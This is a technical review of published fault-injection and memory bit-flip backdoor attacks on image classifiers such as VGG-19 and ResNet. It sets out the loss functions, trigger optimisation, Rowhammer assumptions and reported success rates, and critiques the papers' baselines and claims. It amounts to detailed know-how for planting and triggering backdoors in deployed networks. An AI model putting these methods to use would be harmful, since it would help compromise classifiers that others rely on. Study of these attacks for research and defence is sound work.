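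An early version, called soft knockout, rearranges a network's initial weights. It gathers the smallest weights in certain rows and columns of neighbouring layers, which makes many ReLU inputs negative without changing the overall distribution of the weights. This requires the attacker to control the network's initialization. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve a similar effect using only the training data.

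The first attack changes only the order of the training images. It builds a short opening sequence one image at a time. For each position, it tries every unused image from a pool of 5,000 by training a temporary copy of the network on the sequence so far plus that image. It then keeps the image that gives the lowest sum of weights in the chosen layer. Inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so lower weights tend to push the next layer's inputs below zero.

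The attack had little effect on MNIST. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.93 per cent with normal training and 95.04 per cent when the attacker had chosen the first 100 of the 60,000 pictures. Chance could explain much of this difference, because each figure comes from a single training run and a sequence of 50 pictures lowered accuracy less than one of 20.

The other two attacks add synthetic pictures to the victim's training set. Li and colleagues first damage a local copy of the network, using either the harmful ordering or soft knockout. They then optimise pictures whose gradients match the updates that the damaged network would compute for one digit. The attacker adds 200 of these pictures, all labelled as that digit. The victim starts from its own initial weights and shuffles the data.

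This reduced accuracy from about 96 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent for most choices of digit. The loss is striking for a 0.33 per cent change in the size of the training set, but inactive ReLUs may not have caused it. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but did not count the inactive neurons. Accuracy would also fall by about ten percentage points if the classifier stopped recognising one of the ten digits, and they do not report accuracy for each digit. Adding 2,000 synthetic pictures spread over all ten digits did less lasting harm than adding 200 of a single digit, since accuracy returned to nearly normal within the five passes. This recovery is hard to explain if the neurons were permanently inactive, unless the remaining neurons compensated for them.

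Inactive ReLUs can also make a fault attack less effective. Forcing a neuron to zero has no effect if it already outputs zero on every picture, so the network learns little from faults in a layer full of dead neurons. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues suggest this as one reason their training faults worked less well on very deep networks.

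## Gradient-based fooling images for large networks

Past the first layer, the inequalities in *FooBaR* also depend on which earlier ReLUs are on, and the number of possible patterns quickly becomes too large for a solver. In VGG-19, about 14.5 million ReLUs come before the last group of convolutional layers. In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues therefore replaced the inequalities with a loss and minimised it by gradient descent. The gradient depends only on the on/off pattern for the current picture, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. However, a suitable picture may exist even if this search fails, whereas a solver can prove that none exists.

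### The loss, term by term

Let aₙ be the n-th output of the faulted layer when the infected model receives the picture x′. The faults forced these outputs to zero on photographs of the target class. The attacker now wants a picture that brings them to zero without a fault and still looks like the base pattern x:

minimise L_out(x′) + L_ssim(x′, x).

L_out is a sum of Huber losses, one for each output. An output a contributes

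0.5 a² if a < 0.5, and 0.5 (a − 0.25) otherwise.

The curve is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out. Its slope is a below 0.5 and stays at 0.5 above that, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L_out = Σ min(aₙ, 0.5) ∇aₙ, summed over all n.

A very active neuron gets no more weight in the gradient than a moderately active one, and the weight shrinks as the output approaches zero.

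The other term is L_ssim = 1 − SSIM(x′, x). SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures through a small sliding window. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, its value in one window is

[2μμ′/(μ² + μ′²)] · [2σσ′/(σ² + σ′²)] · [cov/(σσ′)],

where μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses, σ and σ′ the standard deviations, and cov the covariance of the two pictures. The three factors measure luminance, contrast and structure. The index is 1 for identical pictures and never falls below −1.

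Unlike the L2 norm, SSIM depends on where a change falls. If the attacker adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, SSIM drops to 0.67 in a smooth patch of sky with σ = 0.05, but only to 0.97 in a patch of feathers with σ = 0.2. Minimising L_ssim therefore favours changes in the busy parts of a picture, where people are less likely to notice them.

The two terms have very different scales. L_ssim is at most 2, while a layer in the last group of VGG-19 has 100,352 outputs. If a thousand of them equal 2, L_out is 875. The gradient of L_ssim is also zero at the start, because SSIM is at its maximum when the pictures are identical. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues see this imbalance as useful, since the search first exploits the backdoor and gives weight to appearance only once L_out has shrunk. But it also means nothing strictly limits the change. They describe no ε or projection,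 and report neither the norms of their perturbations nor the final SSIM values.

The optimiser is Adam, which divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Its first step moves each pixel by the learning rate, against the sign of the gradient, much like a small step of the fast gradient sign method. The learning rate is 0.015 for VGG-19 and 0.025 for the other two networks. The paper does not specify whether the optimiser works on pixel values from 0 to 1, where a step of 0.015 is about four levels out of 255, or on standardised values, where it is about one level.

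The search stops when the network's confidence in the target class exceeds 0.1 or after 200 steps. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues call 0.1 reasonable because 1,000 equally likely classes would each have a probability of 0.001. It is low compared with the average confidence of 0.95 to 0.97 for successful images in the convolutional *FooBaR* experiment. The target class matters only for this stopping rule, because the loss contains no label.

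### The two-neuron case with gradients

The example from the constraint method had two faulted neurons:

w₁ = (1, −1, 0.5), b₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = (−0.5, 1, −1), b₂ = 0.05.

The table shows plain gradient steps of size 0.4 on L_out alone, starting from the same base pattern.

| Step | Picture | Input to neuron 1 | Input to neuron 2 | L_out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.20, 0.60) | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
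| 1 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.150 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 3 | (0.37, 0.62, 0.40) | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.005 |

For the first two steps, the gradient is 0.5·w₁ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.25). Each step lowers the first neuron's input by 0.45 and raises the second's by 0.4. The second neuron contributes nothing to the gradient because its ReLU is off, so small changes to the picture leave its output at zero. It is on after the second step and affects the search only from then on, whereas a solver uses both inequalities from the start.

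Progress is slow from here on because the two weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The average of the two inputs falls by only a tenth per step. The picture approaches, without reaching, (0.24, 0.61, 0.54), where both inputs would be zero. There, the first pixel would have changed by 0.56, slightly more than the minimum of 0.5 that the inequalities require.

The missing gradient does little harm in this example because the attacker wants neurons in the faulted layer to be inactive. It matters more in earlier layers, where an inactive ReLU blocks the gradient, so the search gets no signal that activating it might help silence the faulted layer.

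### Planting the backdoor by fine-tuning

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues continued training VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet from their published weights, with simulated faults. They trained VGG-19 for one pass through the data and the other two for one or ten. The simulated attacker silences every ReLU in one layer on 90 per cent of the target class's photographs, compared with 50 per cent in *FooBaR*. As in *FooBaR*, the later layers learn to output the target class when the faulted layer is silent.

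The target classes were great grey owl, goose and French bulldog, and each had its own infected model. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the team also trained separate models with faults in a randomly chosen early, middle or deep layer. In DenseNet-121, they faulted only the final ReLU layer. They computed fooling images from about 3,000 photographs, roughly three from each of the other 999 classes. Everything ran on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

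Even a single pass on VGG-19 seems to require many fault injections, contrary to their argument that the attacker avoids these by needing only one pass. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, so 90 per cent is about 1,170. Silencing a layer in the last group of VGG-19 on all 1,170 takes around 117 million instruction skips, whereas faulting a whole layer in *FooBaR*'s fully connected network took 384,000 per pass. The training program also processes photographs in batches of 64. About one batch in 16 contains a photograph of the target class, and the attacker has to disturb the computation for that photograph without affecting the other 63.

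Fine-tuning usually adapts a network to a new task, often by retraining only its last layers. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues point out that retraining only the last layers suits an attack that works best on deep layers. They did not test the attack on a new task, because they wanted results comparable with other ImageNet attacks.

### Success by network and layer

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three targets. The columns headed "> 0.1" count only images for which the model's confidence in the target class exceeded 0.1. The paintings are a random sample of 1,000 from a collection not used in training.

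| Network | Passes | Layer | Photographs | > 0.1 | Paintings | > 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | Early | 6.94% | 5.63% | 37.43% | 33.10% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | Middle | 45.96% | 37.07% | 60.37% | 51.70% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | Deep | 98.30% | 97.06% | 99.70% | 98.73% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | Early | 7.18% | 7.16% | 6.30% | 6.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | Middle | 46.39% | 44.80% | 49.30% | 48.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | Deep | 70.35% | 46.46% | 58.00% | 30.77% |
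| ResNet-50 | 10 | Early | 13.89% | 13.75% | 12.40% | 12.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Middle | 77.87% | 75.54% | 85.47% | 83.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Deep | 97.94% | 90.72% | 97.90% | 89.30% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | Deep | 3.80% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | Deep | 88.94% | 0% | 93.87% | 0% |

The running text of *DeepBaR* gives 82.25 per cent for ResNet-50 after ten passes, but the table gives 97.94. The introduction and the comparison with other attacks also use 97.94, so 82.25 is probably left over from an earlier draft, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

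Success rises with the depth of the faulted layer, except for a dip for ResNet-50 after one pass if only images above the threshold count. This is probably largely because earlier layers have more neurons to silence. A layer in VGG-19's first group has 3.2 million outputs, more than twenty times the number of pixel values in the picture. Breier and colleagues found no solution even with 980 outputs and 784 pixels. Sabour and colleagues also found that small pixel changes moved CaffeNet's early layers much less than its late ones. The network may also have learned a weaker link between silence and the target class when the faults were in early layers. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by reporting how many neurons were still active at the end of each search.

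They offer two reasons why the attack was less effective on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 than on VGG-19. One is that deep networks may already contain many dead ReLUs. The other, which is vague, is that the dense connections of DenseNet-121 store more complex knowledge and so resist the attack. Shortcut connections may be a more concrete explanation. In VGG-19, a silent layer blocks all information about the picture. If the faulted ReLUs sit inside a ResNet block, the shortcut carries that information past them, so the input to later layers still varies with the picture.

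### Why DenseNet-121 stayed below the threshold

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues introduced the threshold because a very uncertain prediction could make the victim suspicious. No fooling image exceeded it on DenseNet-121, so by that standard the attack never succeeded there. The paper's introduction still lists 88.94 per cent next to the figures for the other two networks, without mentioning the threshold.

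The training settings may explain the low confidence. In DenseNet-121, only an averaging step and the last fully connected layer follow the final ReLUs, so when those ReLUs all output zero, the logits are the last layer's 1,000 biases. For the target class to have a probability of 0.1, its bias must be about 4.7 higher than the other 999, assuming those are about equal.

The faults cannot raise the target's bias that far in ten passes. The learning rate starts at 0.001, each batch averages the gradient over 64 photographs, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies a gradient's total effect by about ten. One faulted photograph therefore raises the bias by at most 0.001 × 10/64, or about 0.00016. Ten passes contain about 11,700 faulted photographs, and the learning rate follows a cosine curve that halves its average, so the total increase is at most about 0.9. That can put the target ahead of 999 nearly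 equal competitors, but the classifier would still assign it a probability of only about 0.0025.

This estimate is rough because it leaves out the ordinary photographs, which pull the bias back down, and because real fooling images do not silence the layer completely. It does fit both results. A single pass would add only 0.09, too little to overtake many classes, and the success rate with one pass was 3.80 per cent.

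### Paintings, and the choice of loss

The test with paintings reused the existing faults with new base patterns. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs no pictures resembling the training data, and the success rates support this. However, many paintings show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes. A network that has no strong label for an image to begin with should be easier to push towards another label, with or without a backdoor. This may partly explain why the success rate in VGG-19's early layer rose from 6.94 to 37.43 per cent.

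They also compared the Huber loss with the L1 and L2 losses on ResNet-50 after one pass. The L1 loss sums the outputs, and the L2 loss sums their squares.

| Loss | Early | Middle | Deep | Deep, > 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.10% | 31.41% | 36.40% | 20.74% |
| L2 | 6.42% | 46.03% | 70.10% | 45.32% |
| Huber | 7.18% | 46.39% | 70.35% | 46.46% |

Huber and L2 are practically tied, so the cap on the slope hardly matters. L1 is clearly worse. It weights a barely active neuron as heavily as a strongly active one, which may waste effort in a layer with many weak outputs. This problem does not appear in the two-neuron example, where two L1 steps of size 0.4 lead to (0.2, 0.6, 0.6), at which both neurons are inactive. All three losses also used the same learning rate, which may not suit L1. The comparison does not test removing the SSIM term or using cross-entropy for the target class.

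### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

VGG-19 was 72.38 per cent accurate before the faults and 72.33 per cent after them. The text gives the second figure as 73.329, which looks like an error. ResNet-50 fell from 76.13 to 74.47 per cent after one pass and recovered to 75.18 after ten. DenseNet-121 fell from 74.43 to 73.46 per cent and then rose to 74.47.

The faults may not have caused these losses. Accuracy is higher with ten passes than with one, even though ten passes involve ten times as many faults. Restarting the training of a finished network can disturb it for a while even without faults. To measure this effect, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues would have had to fine-tune a copy without faults, but they used the published weights as the benign model.

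Overall accuracy also reveals almost nothing about accuracy on the target class. If an infected model failed on every great grey owl, its accuracy across 1,000 equally common classes would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points. This is a real risk because the network saw only a tenth of the owl photographs without faults in each pass. Breier and colleagues checked accuracy on each digit separately, but *DeepBaR* has no such check, so its claim that the owner would probably not notice the attack is only partly supported.

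### Relation to attacks without faults

Targeted PGD and *DeepBaR* both start from a single image and follow a gradient. PGD minimises −log p_t within a fixed limit ε, so the attacker can choose a new target t for each image. *DeepBaR* minimises hidden activations, with a soft penalty on visible change. Its attacker chooses the target when injecting faults during training and would have to interfere with training again to change it.

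Representation matching is even closer to the fault-based attack. Sabour and colleagues altered an image to minimise the squared distance between a hidden layer's outputs for that image and its outputs for a guide picture. The L2 version of L_out minimises the same distance, but with all-zero outputs in place of the guide's. In a benign network, matching a photograph of an owl usually leads to the label "owl". The faults give matching an all-zero layer the same effect, so the attacker doesn't need a guide photograph.

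Unlike the universal attacks, *DeepBaR* computes a new δ for each image, using up to 200 gradients, to activate a backdoor that all images share. Weng and colleagues' fixed patterns produced the chosen class less often than *DeepBaR* does at its best, but their attacker needs no faults and only has to add the same pattern to each new image.

### The missing baseline

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compare their method with DeepVenom (2024), which plants a backdoor by flipping memory bits during training, and with a targeted attack from *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The table shows the figures from their comparison.

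| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Model queries | Training data needed | Visibility of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVenom | 97.40% | 97.00% | – | Thousands | 5% | High |
| Wang and colleagues | 99.33% | 99.16% | 99.16% | More than 1,000 | All | Medium |
| *DeepBaR* | 98.30% | 97.94% | 88.94% | 200 | None | Low |

DeepVenom's success rates were measured on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which are smaller networks from the same families. The attack by Wang and colleagues has the highest success rate on all three networks, yet Martínez-Mejía and colleagues conclude that their own approach succeeds more often than the best targeted attacks. They also give the saving in queries as "at least 5 times" in the discussion and 50 times in the conclusion.

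Wang and colleagues solve a harder problem, because their attacker has no access to the target network. They use their own classifier to train a generator that turns a photograph into a perturbation. One loss measures how much the classifier's probabilities for the altered picture differ from its probabilities for a real photograph of the target class, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. For the other loss, they add a small network that uses the outputs of a middle layer to predict whether a picture belongs to the target class, and they train the generator to make altered pictures that this network assigns to that class.

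Wang and colleagues combine the two losses because training on the label alone leaves much of the original class in the picture, which hurts transfer, while training on the features alone transfers better but often fails to produce the target label. They also blank out random squares of the perturbation during training so that its effect cannot depend on one region. Perturbations made with VGG-19 produced the target class on DenseNet-121 in 95.13 per cent of cases, which the targeted universal perturbations of Weng and colleagues almost never did.

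The *DeepBaR* attacker has the infected model's weights and code and needs none of these techniques. The entries on queries and data are also not directly comparable. A "query" in *DeepBaR* is a gradient computed on the attacker's own copy of the network, whereas a trained generator can alter a new picture without querying the target network. Wang and colleagues designed their attack partly for attackers who cannot get the target network's training data, though these attackers still need photographs of the target class.

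The fair comparison for DeepBaR would be an ordinary white-box targeted attack, which *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks With Pattern Injection* (Feng, 2023) describes as using only the input image, the white-box model and the target label. Like DeepBaR, such an attack needs one image, no training data and no surrogate network. Surrogates and extra data are requirements of transfer attacks, but the introduction to *DeepBaR* presents not needing them as the advantage over "traditional targeted adversarial examples".

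Published results suggest that the baseline would be hard to beat. Paniagua and colleagues compared two attacks that, with 60 steps and no faults, reached random targets on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 for at least 99.9 per cent of photographs. *DeepBaR* allows more than three times as many steps and reaches 97.94 and 88.94 per cent. The experiments differ because Paniagua and colleagues used only photographs that the networks labelled correctly, and they did not test VGG-19.

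The team did not run targeted PGD for 200 steps on the same 3,000 photographs for both the benign and the infected models, although this would have taken about as much compute as the searches it did run. Without that test, there is no evidence that the faults help an attacker who already has the weights.

*DeepBaR* compares more favourably with other backdoors. DeepVenom needs a coloured patch that covers 9.76 per cent of the picture, whereas the changes in *DeepBaR*'s example images are faint. A *DeepBaR* attacker also needs no training photographs to construct a trigger. However, *DeepBaR* requires a new search for each picture, whereas an attacker can reuse a patch on any picture.

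The faults could also help an attacker who knows only part of the network. Minimising L_out requires only the weights up to the faulted layer, which for a deep convolutional layer of VGG-19 are at most 14 per cent of the parameters, while targeted PGD requires all of them. Such an attacker could not compute the confidence, so they would have to run a fixed number of steps or query the deployed network. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues assume full access and did not test this case.

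### The check on the benign model

*DeepBaR* defines a condition called "successful validation", under which the benign model must keep the base pattern's label, but never uses it in the results. The July 2024 preprint reports only the success rate and the rate above the threshold, in both the main experiments and the comparisons. No later version seems to exist. The bibliography *Jakub Breier* on csauthors.net, which runs to 2025, lists *FooBaR* as a 2023 journal article but *DeepBaR* only as a preprint.

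Other results in the paper indicate that the faults matter for this loss. Because the loss contains no label, a search on a benign model would produce nearly the same image for each of the three targets, and the model can give that image only one label. For a given layer, a benign VGG-19 could therefore average a success rate of little more than a third over the three targets, compared with 98.30 per cent for the infected models. On DenseNet-121, the success rate of the same search rose from 3.80 to 88.94 per cent when the number of passes with faults increased from one to ten.

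Successful validation is a stricter condition, and many of the images might fail it. The infected VGG-19 differs from the benign one by a single pass at a learning rate of 0.0001, so their weights should be very similar. An image that nearly silences a deep layer in one will probably come close to silencing it in the other. The benign model would then retain little information about the photograph and would tend towards whichever class its later layers favour, rather than the original label. Such an image would still be non-trivial in Breier and colleagues' sense, because the benign model does not give it the target label, but the benign model would also misclassify it.

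## Input triggers optimised together with flipped memory bits

Unlike *DeepBaR*, attacks that flip stored weight bits usually compute one trigger for all pictures, and most alter a network that is already trained and running. The attacker flips a few bits of the network's weights in memory, then adds the trigger to any picture they want mislabelled. Pictures without the trigger should keep their labels so that the owner doesn't notice the attack.

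### One objective for the trigger and the weights

Let θ be the original weights and θ′ the altered ones. The attacker has a small set of clean pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, picks a target class t and solves

minimise Σᵢ [ L(θ′, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ L(θ′, xᵢ + δ, t) ],

where θ′ may differ from θ in at most b bits and δ has to stay within a limit on its size or area. The first loss protects accuracy on clean pictures, the second rewards the target label on pictures with the trigger, and γ sets the balance. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, solve almost exactly this problem, with a trigger that also shifts pixels slightly. Other attacks choose the trigger and the bits one after the other.

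If b = 0, only δ is left to choose, and the problem becomes finding a targeted universal perturbation. Bit flips cannot replace the trigger, because without δ, minimising both losses would require the classifier to give the same image two different labels.

The trigger is usually a patch, a small square of fixed pixel values that overwrites one corner of the picture:

x̂ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Here m is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and Δ holds the patch, whose pixels can take any valid value. Strictly, δ then varies with the image pixels that the patch covers, but the attacker still computes only one pattern.

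Flipping one bit of a weight can change how a network classifies triggered pictures while having little effect on clean ones. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer connects to the target class's logit through an eight-bit weight stored as 5, or 00000101, where one unit stands for 0.01. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes the weight from 0.05 to 0.69. If a clean picture gives the neuron an output of 0.3, the flip raises the target's logit by only 0.19. If the trigger drives the output to 10, the logit rises by 6.4, which is often enough to change the label. With a weaker trigger that drives the output only to 5, the logit would rise by 3.2, so the attacker might need to flip a second bit.

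### Targeted Bit Trojan

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, introduced this kind of attack under the name Targeted Bit Trojan, "Trojan" being another word for a backdoor. They begin by looking for neurons in the last hidden layer that matter for the target class. To do so, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights and keep the largest entries in the target's row. With cross-entropy, the entry for neuron j is

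Σᵢ (p_t(xᵢ) − [yᵢ = t]) hⱼ(xᵢ),

where hⱼ is the neuron's output, p_t is the target's probability, and the bracket is 1 for pictures of the target class and 0 for all others. A neuron therefore tends to rank highly if it is very active on pictures for which the network misjudges the target's probability.

They then optimise the patch to excite these neurons:

minimise Σⱼ (hⱼ(Δ) − 10)², summed over the chosen neurons.

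This is representation matching with a constant instead of a guide picture, as in *DeepBaR*, but the constant is 10 rather than 0. The network's input during this step is the patch surrounded by zeros, so the attacker needs no photographs. However, the patch may excite the neurons less once a photograph surrounds it, the same mismatch that Mopuri and colleagues found in their data-free attack.

Finally, the attacker uses gradient descent on the two losses to adjust the weights between the chosen neurons and the target's logit. The bits that differ between the old and new eight-bit values are the ones to flip. This procedure limits the number of weights that change but not the number of bits.

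The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the unaltered network is 91.9 per cent accurate. The patch covers 10 by 10 pixels of each 32 by 32 image.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.70% | 79.54% |
| 24 | 84 | 91.93% | 82.28% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.23% | 89.09% |
| 188 | 803 | 95.62% | 89.23% |

The attack in the paper's headline result flips 84 of 88 million bits, but it also lowers the network's accuracy by almost ten percentage points, which an owner could easily notice. Rakin and colleagues call this setting aggressive and regard about 97 changed weights as the best compromise.

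The position of the patch also matters. For one target class, moving it from the bottom right to the top left raised the success rate from 80.82 to 96.41 per cent. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 99.98 per cent of pictures and left ResNet-18 with 69.14 per cent accuracy. It did badly on SVHN, where it succeeded on 73.81 per cent of pictures and reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 99.56 to 73.87 per cent.

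### From hundreds of flips to about a dozen

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, changed both the trigger and the search for bits. Their patch has to excite the important neurons and also produce the target label on real pictures, so it is already a targeted universal attack before any bit flips. They then alter one weight at a time and stop once the attack succeeds on 94 per cent of pictures. To find the most useful weight w, they compute

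F = |∂L/∂w| · (w_max − w),

where w_max is the largest weight magnitude already present in that group of parameters. They consider only weights whose increase would lower the loss. F is then a linear estimate of how much a change to that one weight could help. After choosing a weight, they test 20 possible values and keep the best.

The next table uses Chen and colleagues' own comparison. Each pair of figures gives Targeted Bit Trojan first and ProFlip second.

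| Network and data | Bits flipped | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 413 / 12 | 93.2% / 97.9% | 89.1% / 90.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 557 / 16 | 93.5% / 94.8% | 86.1% / 88.1% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 565 / 20 | 73.8% / 94.5% | 73.9% / 95.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 568 / 19 | 99.9% / 97.4% | 69.1% / 68.3% |

ProFlip consistently needs far fewer bit flips than the older attack. The two attacks' effects on accuracy are closer than the raw figures make them look, because the two teams started from different networks. On CIFAR-10, both attacks lower ResNet-18's accuracy by about 2.8 points. ProFlip can also change parameters outside the last layer. In both VGG-16 networks, it selected the biases of the second-to-last convolutional layer, and Chen and colleagues attribute the older attack's failure on SVHN to its choice of layer.

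Bai and colleagues replaced the visible patch with faint noise over the whole picture, limited to 0.04 per pixel value, and a slight warping. They optimise the trigger and the bits together. Gradient descent needs continuous variables, so they let each bit θₖ take any value between 0 and 1 and require that

Σₖ (θₖ − ½)² = n/4,

with n the number of bits. No term can exceed ¼, so the sum reaches n/4 only if every θₖ is exactly 0 or 1. The search can therefore pass through fractional values but has to end on real bits. On ImageNet, ten flips gave a success rate of 95.2 per cent and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.5 to 68.6 per cent. Fifteen people rated how hard the triggers were to see on a scale from 1 to 5. The noise averaged 4.0, the patch of Rakin and colleagues 1.0.

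### What the trigger achieves without any flips

Three studies tested the trigger both with and without altered weights. The most recent, *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attacked two small ResNet-20 models, one with eight-bit weights and the other with 32-bit weights.

| Study | Network and data | Trigger alone | With flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50.96% | 97.9% |
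| | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.63% | 94.8% |
| | VGG-16, SVHN | 83.46% | 94.5% |
| | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 44.22% | 94.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| | VGG-16, SVHN | 64.7% | 78.0% |
| | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| Roy and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 62% | 95% |
| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 49% | 90% |

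The bit flips raise the attack success rate by 3 to 50 percentage points. They matter most on ImageNet, where a fixed trigger has to make the target class score higher than 999 others. On CIFAR-10, the noise trigger alone reaches 91 per cent and the flips raise this to 94 per cent, so an attacker who would accept the lower rate does not need them.

These figures may also understate how well a trigger can work by itself. Chen and colleagues designed theirs partly to excite neurons for the later flips, and a patch designed only to produce the label might do better. The ImageNet figure from Bai and colleagues is close to the 77.0 per cent that Weng and colleagues reached on ResNet-50 with fixed patterns of nearly the same strength.

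Part of the gain comes from adapting the trigger to the altered weights. When Bai and colleagues fixed the trigger first and chose the bit flips afterwards, the attack succeeded on 89.2 per cent of ImageNet images. Optimising the two together raised the success rate by six percentage points.

### Trigger size against number of flips

When the trigger is stronger, the bit flips don't have to change the model as much. Rakin et al. and Chen et al. each varied the size of the trigger patch on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

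| Patch | Targeted Bit Trojan: flips | Success | ProFlip: patch alone | ProFlip: flips | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 645 | 89.40% | 25.65% | 42 | 91.13% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 626 | 92.03% | 34.54% | 8 | 94.10% |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 623 | 93.41% | 50.96% | 12 | 96.5% |
| 11 × 11 pixels | 627 | 95.97% | 66.3% | 3 | 96.6% |

For ProFlip, enlarging the patch reduces the number of flips from 42 to 3. The decline is uneven because the search counts changed weights, and changing one weight may take three flips or seven. For the older attack, the number of flips stays at about 625 from the 9 by 9 patch upwards, which hardly supports Rakin and colleagues' conclusion that a larger patch needs fewer flips. They kept the number of changed weights almost constant, so a larger patch could mainly improve the results rather than reduce the flips. Clean accuracy rose from 77.24 per cent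 with the smallest patch to 90.56 per cent with the largest.

More flips cannot always make up for a weak trigger. With noise of at most 0.01 per pixel value, the attack by Bai and colleagues succeeded on 10.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, which is about chance. Success rose to 35.5 per cent at 0.02 and to 97.9 per cent at 0.05, where the attack needed only six flips. The single-weight example suggests why. If the trigger raises a neuron's output only from 0.3 to 0.5, a weight change large enough to relabel triggered pictures will also relabel many clean ones.

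### Replacing blocks of weights

Flipping a bit in a stored weight changes only that weight. In *Deep-TROJ* (2024), Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues instead attack the page table, the index a computer uses to find data in memory. Changing an address in the table makes the computer read one block of the network's weights in place of another. The attacker can therefore alter many weights at once but cannot choose their values freely, because the replacement must be an existing block.

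The method ranks blocks of 128 weights by the length of their gradient and picks the top five. It then optimises these blocks together with the patch, using an extra loss that pulls each block towards the direction of some existing block. After each pass through the data, it replaces each optimised block with the most similar existing block.

With five address changes, the attack succeeded on 99.92 per cent of ImageNet pictures for ResNet-50 and 99.99 per cent for DenseNet-121, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the patch from 9 by 9 to 12 by 12 pixels raised the success rate for ResNet-20 from 91.29 to 99.07 per cent.

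Ahmed and colleagues compare their five address changes with ProFlip's twelve bit flips, but the counts are not equivalent, because five address changes can alter up to 640 weights. Their attacker also uses far more data, either all the CIFAR-10 training pictures or 5 per cent of ImageNet's in each pass, while Chen and colleagues used 256 pictures.

The contribution of the faults is also unclear. Ahmed and colleagues report success rates "before attack" of about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet. These are the rates expected by chance, and they do not say which trigger the rates refer to. Optimised triggers work well alone in the other studies, so the final patch would probably do much better than chance on the unaltered networks.

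The assumed block size may also be too small. Memory pages in Roy and colleagues' experiments hold 4 kilobytes, or 4,096 eight-bit weights. If one changed address redirects a whole page, it replaces 32 times the number of weights assumed in the optimisation, and a suitable replacement would be harder to find.

### Which bits a real memory chip will flip

As Roy and colleagues point out, Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip are purely algorithmic. Both attacks were carried out by changing the weights in software, on the assumption that an attacker could do the same in memory. Bai and colleagues also got their results from altered copies of networks, as did Ahmed and colleagues, who rely on earlier work to show that address changes are possible.

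The assumption that an attacker can flip any chosen bit is a strong one. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, and these cells differ from chip to chip. An attacker may be able to influence where a weight is stored, but its eight bits move together. On CIFAR-10, ProFlip changed one of its two weights by flipping five bits. If vulnerable cells are scattered independently, the chance that five particular cells are all vulnerable is 0.0005⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a low total number of flips does not make an attack practical.

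OneFlip (2025) needs to flip only one chosen bit in a network with 32-bit weights. Hommes and colleagues credit it with creating a backdoor through actual Rowhammer flips. A single flip can have a large effect because part of each 32-bit number is an exponent. Flipping one exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.005 into 1.28, 256 times as large. If the trigger drives the neuron that this weight multiplies to 10, the flip adds 12.75 to a logit. In an eight-bit network, a flip cannot move a weight outside the fixed range set for its layer.

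Real attacks also flip bits the attacker did not choose. Roy and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the design by first measuring which bits flip on a given memory module. They then looked for an assignment of the network's data to memory pages in which all the flips together, wanted or not, produce the backdoor. They accepted an assignment only if the network's accuracy stayed above a set minimum.

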